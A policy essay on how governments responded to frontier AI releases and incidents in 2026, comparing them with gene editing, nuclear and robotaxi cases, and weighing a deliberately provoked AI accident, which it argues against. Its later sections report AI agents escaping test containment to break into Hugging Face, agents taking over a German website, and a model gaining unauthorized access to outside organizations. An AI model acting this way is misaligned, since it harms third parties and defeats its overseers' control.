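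Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks. If that was the aim, a ban covering only foreigners would not have achieved it. Transformer concluded that officials had wanted to block the model for everyone and used export controls because those were the tool they had.

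Anthropic complied but objected the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company considered the reported weakness narrow and found that other companies' public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the Amazon report had shown Fable 5 doing. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments" at the frontier. It still thought the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

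The objection was reasonable, but it weakened Anthropic's position as an advocate of restraint. The company had asked for a power to block releases, then refused when officials asked it to hold one back voluntarily. Its defenders could reply that a phone call is different from a rule with clear criteria, though officials could answer that they had no such rule and could only call and ask.

On June 26 Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 from the controls for more than 100 selected American organizations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless requests.

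Anthropic also committed to working more closely with the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter required the company to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for future models. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not comply. Anthropic separately promised early access to its most capable models, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for their research. It asked the government to write such rules into law and apply them equally to all frontier developers.

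### OpenAI's limited release

For two weeks, Anthropic's rivals faced no restrictions. Then Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

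OpenAI agreed. On June 26 it released the model to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. It called the limit a short-term step and the strongest path to a broad release in the coming weeks.

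The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, then examined the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. A White House official disputed the source's description, saying in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

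### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The June order had given agencies 60 days to design the voluntary review. On August 3 the White House announced that it had met the deadline but would not disclose the result. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration had classified the tests and the thresholds at which a model would count as dangerous. It left the framework itself unclassified but did not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

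*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers had largely missed that preview. A company that has seen the rules can prepare its next model for the review during training, but a smaller one that hasn't seen them has to guess. Secrecy therefore gives large developers an advantage even if the rules treat everyone alike.

On September 2, Allen (2026) announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had sued for the documents. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the White House cyber office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered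 and whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

The secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the framework slows development. The review could be slowing several companies if agencies regularly ask for changes or extra weeks, or it could be a formality if they approve most models without objection. Releases did not stop, since Anthropic was offering the newer Mythos 5.1 to approved security professionals by October.

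### Licensing, or a quarrel with one company?

Many observers, including think tanks that seldom agree about regulation, concluded that the United States had acquired de facto licensing, a system in which developers need the government's approval in practice though no law requires it. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step amounted to licensing but that together they did. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called the outcome "a licensing system in disguise". The Foundation for American Innovation complained in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

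On this reading, Anthropic's disclosure worked quickly. The administration had opposed AI regulation in March, but it signed the executive order 56 days after the Mythos announcement and had restricted the newest models of two leading developers by day 80.

The other interpretation is that officials were punishing a company they disliked. In February, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Two weeks after the June directive, no rival had received a similar letter, although Anthropic had found that rival models could do what the Amazon report described. Speculation about retaliation began immediately, and the government did not publish its reasons, which could have answered it.

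The treatment of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence for choosing between these readings. Suppose an observer in mid-June thought it equally likely that officials were responding to capability or pursuing a grudge. The chance that they would restrict the next model of similar power might be 80 percent if they were responding to capability and 20 percent if they were pursuing a grudge. After the restriction on GPT-5.6, the observer should put the probability of the capability reading at 80 percent. But officials with a grudge might also restrict a second company to look fair. If that raises the 20 percent to 50, the restriction raises the probability of the capability reading only to about 62 percent.

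Other evidence makes such a cover story less likely. OpenAI had been working with the government on the release since before the action against Anthropic. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, adding, "This is what's happening with models of that caliber." OpenAI's own results support the comparison, since its model was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) took the request to OpenAI to mean that the government had not singled Anthropic out, as did many readers.

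The difference in treatment can also be explained without a grudge. Anthropic had already released its model and refused a request to pause, while OpenAI agreed to a request before launching. A government with few tools might well send an order to the first company and a polite request to the second. The government could also have worried that the bypass would expose more than the Amazon researchers had demonstrated. Bad relations may still have made officials quicker to compel Anthropic, and Anthropic slower to trust them. The Center for American Progress, despite its harsh criticism, acknowledged that another administration might have taken similar action.

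The most plausible account is that officials acted because of the models' capability, and that Anthropic's refusal shaped much of their response. If so, "de facto licensing" fairly describes what those two companies experienced in June and July. It is less certain that the term describes the whole industry afterward, because the framework is secret and both public cases involved models that were unusually good at cyberattacks. A developer whose model was dangerous in some other way might not have faced any review.

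### How much of this did the disclosure cause?

The disclosure seems to have strongly influenced the executive order. The order dealt with the danger that Mythos had revealed, and directed the Treasury and two security agencies to set up a clearinghouse where companies and the government would find and repair software flaws. It named community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities among those who needed help. Even Anthropic's critics connected its warnings to the government's actions. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed the June directive on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another think tank, wrote that Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls, though he thought the directive escalated the politicization of AI.

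Officials would have learned of the danger before long anyway, because GPT-5.6 reached a similar level of capability 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. Without Mythos, the government might have had the same debate about OpenAI's model in the summer, so Anthropic may have brought that debate forward by two or three months. The extra time could still be valuable, because agencies used it to set up a response.

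Amazon set off the directive with a private report. Anthropic's own disclosures played a smaller part, though the April announcement probably made officials more receptive by showing them what a model of this kind could do if its safeguards failed. A developer hoping to repeat the effect could not control what another company would tell the White House two months later.

### How long were the delays?

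The dates allow a rough estimate of how long each measure kept a model from its users.

| Model | Who limited access | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic, by choice | 63 days until the public got a model with similar underlying capabilities |
| Fable 5 | Commerce Department, by directive | 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | Commerce Department, by directive | 14 days for selected US organizations, longer for others |
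| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | 13 days |

The figure for GPT-5.6 assumes that OpenAI would otherwise have released the model to the public on June 26, as Altman said it had planned. The true delay could be shorter, because OpenAI used the preview to find problems with its safeguards that it might have had to fix later. It could also be longer if earlier talks with officials had already pushed the launch back. The estimate for Fable 5 is firmer because customers were using the model when it became unavailable.

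Anthropic's own restraint thus lasted over three times as long as the withdrawal the government imposed. Anthropic also lost more time than OpenAI, and until June 26 only Anthropic was losing time. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, judged that the end of the restrictions had returned the market to its previous position. Gaining even one of the extra years that Amodei hoped for in September would take about 19 withdrawals as long as Fable 5's.

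Neither measure called for a company to stop training. But the directive indirectly affected development by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's best models for two weeks. The request to OpenAI allowed the company to keep using GPT-5.6 internally, including to work on the model's successor.

A regular review might not slow development much either. Suppose a developer finishes a model every 90 days and each one waits 30 days for approval. The public gets every model a month late, but the models still arrive 90 days apart. The review gives defenders a month to repair software before each release, which was the purpose of the June order. It would slow progress only if the reviews kept getting longer, or if a developer had to wait for the result before training its next model.

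### Why GPT-2 brought no rule

OpenAI had withheld a model on safety grounds seven years earlier. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could write several paragraphs of convincing text, but released only a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam and to impersonate others. OpenAI suggested that governments track the progress of such systems more closely. It released larger versions in stages and the full model on November 5, 264 days after the announcement. No government made a rule in response.

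The threat from GPT-2 was much harder to verify than a security flaw. An engineer can confirm that a flaw exists by reproducing it, and the repair is further evidence. Whether machine-written text would mislead many people depended on how others used it and how readers reacted. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. By August, two young researchers had built a similar model for about $50,000 in computing costs. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

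Mythos also threatened systems that governments already had a duty to protect, such as their own networks, the banks and the power grid. Security agencies could treat it as a new kind of cyberattack, whereas no agency was clearly responsible for plausible text. By 2026 the government also had a testing office and nearly two years of experience examining Anthropic's models before release. It had neither in 2019, so an official who took OpenAI's warning seriously would have had nobody to send to examine the model.

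The two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. But they are evidence against the idea that withholding a model is enough to persuade governments to act. OpenAI held back GPT-2 for about four times as long as Anthropic kept Mythos-level capabilities from the public, and governments took no action in response.

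## Can a provocative release or an accident bring rules on everyone?

Anthropic's Mythos disclosure led to restrictions on two companies, though no one was hurt. An accident or a shocking release might push officials further, but they could blame the organization responsible and leave its competitors alone. A developer that wants an industry-wide slowdown needs officials to blame the technology itself. Officials have reacted both ways to events in biology, nuclear power and self-driving cars.

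### Bird flu and gene-edited babies

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had done similar work. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Both scientists wanted to show that a pandemic strain could arise naturally. Many critics worried more about the experiments than about a natural pandemic, and in December a US advisory board urged two journals to leave key details out of the papers.

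In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. It was easier to arrange than a pause among AI developers would be, because few laboratories did this work and they had no customers to lose.

In October 2014, the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza or two other viruses more dangerous. That summer, federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, and staff had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. None of these accidents involved experiments like Fouchier's, but they made officials less confident that any laboratory was safe. The White House replaced the pause with case-by-case reviews in December 2017.

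That was close to an industry-wide slowdown, since it held back a whole class of research for just over three years. But the government exempted about half of the 21 projects it had first halted, and it could only ask privately funded scientists to stop. It acted by withholding funding, which would have much less effect on AI developers that raise billions from investors and customers.

The Chinese scientist He Jiankui caused shock in November 2018 when he announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. Chinese guidelines already forbade this but set no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sent him to prison for three years for practicing medicine illegally. China then changed the law, and since March 2021 anyone who implants a gene-edited human embryo has faced up to seven years in prison.

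Officials can therefore punish the offender and also restrict everyone else in the field. China had reason to do both, because other laboratories had the same editing tools. But its general rule applied only within China. Scientists from seven countries called for a worldwide moratorium on the births of gene-edited babies in 2019, but governments never agreed on one.

### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Researchers have not firmly linked any death to the radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still treated the accident as an industry-wide problem, and it had good evidence. In 1977 a similar valve had stuck open, without serious damage, at an Ohio reactor from the same manufacturer, and the Pennsylvania operators had never learned of it.

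The commission had the manufacturer's other reactors shut down for changes. It issued no full-power license for a new reactor until August 1980, and it ordered every US plant to improve its training and emergency planning. It could do this without waiting for Congress because it already licensed every commercial reactor in the country.

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, an essay on an online forum, draws on Three Mile Island to predict that a disaster caused by an AI company would lead to substantial restrictions on AI research. It argues that people would blame the AI industry, as they blamed the nuclear industry after the accident. Some people had argued that governments would do little, since COVID-19 killed millions and led to few precautions against the next pandemic. The essay attributes that weak response to most people seeing the pandemic as a natural event.

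That distinction is useful, but the essay goes too far in claiming that the accident made new American reactors uneconomic. Utilities had already canceled dozens of orders in the mid-1970s as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. The accident did halt licensing for over a year and raise the cost of plants still under construction.

### Cruise and Waymo

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, kept carrying passengers in the same city, and in March 2024 another state agency let it expand.

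The department considered Cruise's cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information by not showing officials the part of the video with the dragging. Cruise disputed the accusation, but it later admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

The safety regulator had authority over every company, but it responded to a serious accident by removing only Cruise, which benefited Cruise's main competitor, Waymo. Waymo's cars had not done anything similar, and nobody could accuse Waymo of hiding the video. An AI developer that caused an accident in the hope of slowing everyone could likewise be stopped while its competitors continued.

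### What ChatGPT changed in Europe

ChatGPT alarmed governments even though it had caused no accident. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by their use, such as hiring or policing, and had no specific rules for models that could serve many purposes. Member states had begun to discuss this gap before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The version they approved six days later left most details of the rules for these models to be decided later.

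By June 2023 the European Parliament wanted to impose duties directly on the companies that made general-purpose AI models, including risk assessments and summaries of the copyrighted material used in training. France, Germany and Italy resisted that autumn, partly to protect European developers. The December compromise required all providers of these models to document them, and providers of the most powerful ones to also test for serious risks and report incidents.

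ChatGPT probably made those rules broader and more urgent, and they bound OpenAI's competitors as well. But the duties did not apply until August 2025, 32 months after the launch, and they did not limit the speed of development. OpenAI had not released ChatGPT to provoke stricter rules, and it had lobbied against treating general-purpose models as high-risk by default.

A national regulator acted much faster, but only against one company. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available there.

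### The Grok images

In late December 2025, xAI added an image-editing feature to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Within days, users were making realistic sexualized images of real women and girls without their consent, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. The law firm Paul, Weiss says the European Commission, two British regulators and Ireland's data protection commission opened formal investigations into images of this kind.

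The EU also made a rule for everyone. It was already amending the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, and negotiators added an unplanned ban on sexualised AI deepfakes. They agreed on it on May 7, 2026 (Free Malaysia Today, *EU strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*, 2026). The ban has applied since December 2 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*), about eleven months after the images appeared.

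According to the law firm Cooley, the ban covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Paul, Weiss, another law firm, explains that the ban also covers systems not designed for this if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. Every company that offers an image generator in the EU therefore has to consider the ban, including those that had no scandal.

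The victims were easy to identify and sympathize with. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, said that the apps "impact real people, overwhelmingly women". The ban was also narrow, and few people would defend the conduct it covered. A developer with adequate safeguards can release its next model as soon as it could have without the ban. The same package even gave the industry more time by postponing the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses.

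### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The Hugging Face break-in is the closest recent example of an AI accident that could have slowed the whole industry. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when they escaped, and it disclosed the break-in on July 21, 2026. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, later told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that around 700 took part in the break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

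The incident slowed OpenAI. The company introduced strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity", and Altman has said it paused training that summer. Its competitors did not have to adopt similar controls.

Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI company to shut down or limit a model in an emergency. Defying such an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

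The bill might not have covered the break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies only to systems that companies offer to others, and only to incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. In late November the bill was still in committee, but Lieu, who was about to join the House Democratic leadership, wanted a vote before the end of the year.

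At the Senate hearing on September 30, Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research called the recent incidents "our warning shots". The senators took the incidents seriously but disagreed about slowing down. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, expected China to continue if the United States paused. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which censors the internet so heavily, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

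The White House asked more of all the leading companies without legally requiring it. In October its new AI task force told them to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. In December the six companies that had signed the September accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remained voluntary and that the auditors had no deadline for finishing.

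The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from early December, would go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that it would let the government limit how fast the capabilities of frontier models grow, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. The liability rule closely fits the Hugging Face break-in, although the bill also followed Amodei's essays and an election, which could also have prompted it. Most of the bill's measures would start 18 months after it took effect, so even if it became law in June 2027, they would not apply until about the end of 2028.

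### Europe's response to the break-ins

The European Commission could respond under existing law. By September it was investigating an earlier incident, from May, in which thousands of OpenAI agents had allegedly taken control of a German website. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that OpenAI had sent the Commission an incident report.

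The inquiry soon went beyond OpenAI. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. According to the Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies gave the Commission documents voluntarily, but its AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the AI Office's first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

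On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could begin that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

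An investigation binds only the companies it targets, but this one could set a precedent for the rest. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers think the exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the Commission took that view and the courts agreed, every provider of comparable models in the EU would have to contain its tests properly. That might slow some testing, but would not set a limit on training.

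### What makes a response general

The table compares the seven cases. Some of the entries are judgments, and the selection leaves out accidents that officials ignored.

| Case | Could others have caused the same thing? | Who could act quickly? | Identifiable victims | Who was bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 experiments | Yes, two groups already had | US funders | None | All US-funded work of that kind, with exemptions |
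| He Jiankui | Yes | Chinese courts and lawmakers | The twins, though unnamed | He, then everyone in China |
| Three Mile Island | Yes, a similar fault had occurred | A regulator that licensed every reactor | Nearby residents | Every US reactor |
| Cruise | Waymo's record suggested not | A regulator that gave each company its own permit | One pedestrian | Cruise |
| ChatGPT | Yes | EU lawmakers with a bill in progress | None in particular | All providers in the EU |
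| Grok | Yes | EU lawmakers with a bill in progress | Many women and girls | All providers in the EU |
| Hugging Face | Yes, Anthropic had similar incidents | The European Commission | The companies affected | Nobody under a new binding rule |

The clearest difference between Cruise and the other cases is whether other companies shared the cause of the problem. Officials regulate a field when they think the next accident could come from anyone in it. Competitors have good reason to argue that it couldn't come from them, and one with a clean record can be convincing. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's disclosure of its own incidents made it harder to dismiss the problem as OpenAI's carelessness.

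The cause also has to be clear, because officials who cannot agree on what happened will struggle to write a rule against it. One reply to the forum essay imagines a nuclear explosion that some experts blame on an AI system and others on human hackers, terrorists or poor security. By the time investigators could make a fairly convincing case that the AI was responsible, public attention would have shifted to other news.

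An existing regulator makes a response faster, but not necessarily industry-wide. The agencies that dealt with Three Mile Island and Cruise both had strong powers, but used them differently because they saw different causes. A bill already under negotiation may be a better way to bind everyone. European negotiators added the ChatGPT and Grok rules to laws they were already working on. Congress had no comparable bill close to passing when the Hugging Face break-in happened.

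Broad restrictions don't depend much on identifiable victims. Cruise's accident had the clearest victim but drew the narrowest response, while the H5N1 experiments hurt nobody and led to a halt in a whole line of research. Victims probably have more effect on what a rule prohibits. Lawmakers who responded to the Grok images banned the specific harm they had seen, at little cost to the rest of the industry. A general slowdown would cost the industry far more, so even an accident with a shared cause and sympathetic victims might produce only a ban on whatever went wrong.

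### The case for provoking regulation on purpose

If governments act only after visible harm, someone who expects a catastrophe might want a smaller disaster to happen first. The argument is that AI accidents will become more destructive as models improve, and a serious one would bring strict rules, so an early accident, while models are still limited, could save more people than it hurts. The forum essay expressed sympathy for people who hope for a botched disaster that leaves humanity a second chance, but did not propose causing one.

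In a milder version, the developer provokes regulators with a startling but reasonably safe release instead of an accident. Altman has long argued that releasing AI systems gradually gives society and governments time to understand them and adapt. On this view, such a release serves the public because officials learn more from using a system than from reading about it. ChatGPT's effect on the AI Act gives the argument some support. But the release also drew more money and competitors into the field, so it may have sped up development far more than the resulting rules slowed it.

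The argument for causing harm depends on several numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a slowdown would prevent 100 units of harm, and a provocation causes 5 units and has a 10 percent chance of bringing the slowdown about. The expected benefit is 10, so the plan appears worthwhile. But if the same slowdown had an even chance of coming anyway, perhaps after a genuine accident, the provocation adds an expected benefit of only 5, which equals the harm it causes. Any further risk, such as discrediting honest advocates of a slowdown, would then make the plan do more harm than good.

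A developer convinced of the danger is also likely to be too optimistic about these numbers. A related problem, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, is that the most mistaken developer decides for everyone, because any of them can act alone. If each of five frontier developers independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a provocation is justified, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent.

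### The case against it

Even if the numbers were favorable, a company would have no right to harm people who had never agreed to take part. If a hospital's computers failed, its patients would suffer for a political strategy chosen by the company's executives. Nobody has given an AI developer the authority to impose risks on people for the public good. Elected governments sometimes do so, but voters can remove them and courts can review their decisions.

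Deception is a further problem, both practical and moral. Officials treat an accident as evidence about a technology because they assume nobody arranged it, so a staged accident would mislead them about how often such things happen. If the developer admitted its purpose, officials could reasonably conclude that the danger came from the developer rather than the technology. Its case would then resemble Cruise's much more than Three Mile Island's. The plan therefore works only if the developer lies and keeps the lie secret from employees, investigators and courts.

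The developer would face severe legal risks. After the Hugging Face break-in, an advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking a court to bar OpenAI's agents from accessing outside systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit meritless. At the September hearing that Liu covered, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said that existing laws on negligence, defective products and unfair practices might also apply to such incidents. He added that criminal laws fit autonomous systems poorly because prosecutors usually have to prove human intent. Intent would be easier to prove if a developer had provoked the incident deliberately, and internal messages discussing the plan would be strong evidence.

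Cruise lost much of its standing because it wasn't fully open about an accident it hadn't intended, so a company caught causing one on purpose could expect worse. Exposure would also hurt people who had no part in the plan. Opponents of regulation already accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to obtain favorable rules. Proof that a company had caused an accident on purpose would let them dismiss the next genuine accident, or a warning from an independent researcher.

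Even a successful provocation might produce bad rules. One participant in the forum discussion feared that Congress would respond to a disaster with rules that seemed sensible to legislators but accidentally outlawed some good approaches to safety. Another said that a warning shot could speed AI up or slow it down, and that they would "strongly advise" against causing one. The rules that followed the Grok scandal were more sensible than those the first participant feared, but they addressed a harm that legislators could easily understand.

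### Controlled demonstrations

A developer can show officials a danger without harming anyone by running a controlled demonstration, in which the model attacks only systems that the developer owns or has permission to test. The public gets no access to the model, and officials know beforehand which parts are staged. Independent experts can watch, repeat the test and say whether the result is as alarming as the developer claims. Anthropic's Mythos disclosure met much of this standard, because the company reported flaws to the people who could fix them and limited access to the model.

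A harmful release differs from a contained demonstration in who bears the risk and whether it can be undone. A developer can stop a contained demonstration, but nobody can reliably recall the copies of a dangerous model once its weights are public. A company that says it released such a model to inform the public could have given officials most of the same information privately.

A well-intentioned demonstration can still get out of control, however. OpenAI ran its July test in an environment it considered highly isolated, but the models got out using the abilities the test was meant to measure. A developer that plans a demonstration to frighten officials needs stronger containment than it thinks necessary. Outsiders should check that containment, because the developer has a reason to choose a dramatic test over a safe one.

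A demonstration can also change what officials want to restrict. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to warn about a virus in nature, but governments restricted research like theirs. The European inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic likewise concern how companies test their models. Stricter rules on testing could be worthwhile, but a developer that hoped to slow training might get only more expensive safety tests.

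Evidence from several companies at once would be the most likely to support a general rule. If independent evaluators ran the same contained test on every leading developer's models and most of the models failed, no company could easily present itself as the safe exception. A single developer can offer its own model for such a test and publish the result, but testing its competitors' models would require their cooperation or a government order.

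## Would officials believe the developer, and would halting its own work convince them?

A developer that rules out provoking an accident can still try to persuade officials by stating its concerns, presenting evidence and making sacrifices of its own. In late 2026 Anthropic was asking for a slowdown more insistently than its rivals, but its commercial interests gave officials plenty of reasons to doubt it.

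### The case for doubting the company

Anthropic leads the market that it wants the government to slow down, and it kept releasing models while it asked. On November 19, 68 days after Amodei first called for pacing, it sold shares to the public. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and Anthropic began trading as a $1.5 trillion company (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). Amodei published his second appeal eleven days after the sale. Anthropic's sales were running at $65 billion a year in August, so it could also easily afford the fixed costs of most rules.

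David Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture since October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes him calling it a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026), Sacks thinks Anthropic is frightening the government into adopting strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would eliminate startups and open-source competitors. He expected AI models to wait in queues like those at the DMV, the state office that issues driver's licenses, while Chinese developers carried on.

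In September, Trump's former AI czar dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he wanted them to stop seeking an antitrust exemption and an approval process that would replace product liability. He thought liability and market pressure already disciplined them.

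The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, made part of this charge testable. An audit costs a large company and a small one about the same, while liability grows with the harm a company's products do. A dominant developer looking for an advantage would therefore ask for audits and keep quiet about liability, and Erickson noted that Amodei did this in his September essay. He added that some of Anthropic's early investors fund groups that campaign for AI regulation. Erickson said that Anthropic's model, Claude, had written most of the column and agreed with its conclusion. Claude's agreement is weak evidence, because chatbots often go along with the case a user asks them to build.

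A more awkward criticism came from Karpf (2026), who thinks Amodei is sincere. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* argued that everything in the September plan would benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise any part that got in its way. Karpf pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. His claim that Amodei wanted the industry to regulate itself is less fair, because Amodei had asked in June for a federal agency that could block his company's models.

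Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes a post by Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law. He wrote that technology companies have long said one thing and then paid lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI, which had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

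### How the companies lobbied on particular bills

Bores's accusation fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. The table compares their positions on four measures.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024), safety duties for the largest models | Asked for weaker enforcement, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs | Opposed it and preferred federal rules | The governor vetoed it |
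| A federal ban on state AI laws (2025) | Opposed it | Had asked the White House for relief from state laws | The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it |
| California's SB 53 (2025), transparency and protection for whistleblowers | Endorsed it before it passed | Said after it passed that it could "live with it" | Became law |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025), safety plans and incident reports | Worried that an early version was too broad, then supported the final one | Supported the final one | Became law after the governor weakened it |

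Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture*. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reports that Anthropic called the federal ban "too blunt". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped to fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws and campaigned against Bores when he ran for Congress. OpenAI described this as Brockman's personal spending. Anthropic, in contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

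In July 2024, Anthropic asked California to remove from SB 1047 the state's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred. Two years later, Amodei asked Congress to create a power to block models before they could do harm, which is awkward given the earlier request. He plausibly explains that nobody knew in 2024 what form the risks would take. But Anthropic was also much smaller then, so a strict law would have burdened it more than it would now.

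None of these bills tests whether a company would accept a slowdown. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require disclosures that Anthropic was already making, so it could support them without changing much, and by early December 2026 Congress had not voted on any bill that would hold back frontier training. The draft SAFE AI Act would be a much better test because it would limit capability growth. Officials could watch which provisions each company's lobbyists, and the trade associations it funds, try to remove.

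### Replies to the capture charge

A company can profit from a warning that is true. DuPont expected to make money from a treaty on the ozone layer, and the ozone layer really was thinning. The charge of regulatory capture is a reason for officials to seek better evidence than the company's word, but it is not evidence of how dangerous AI is.

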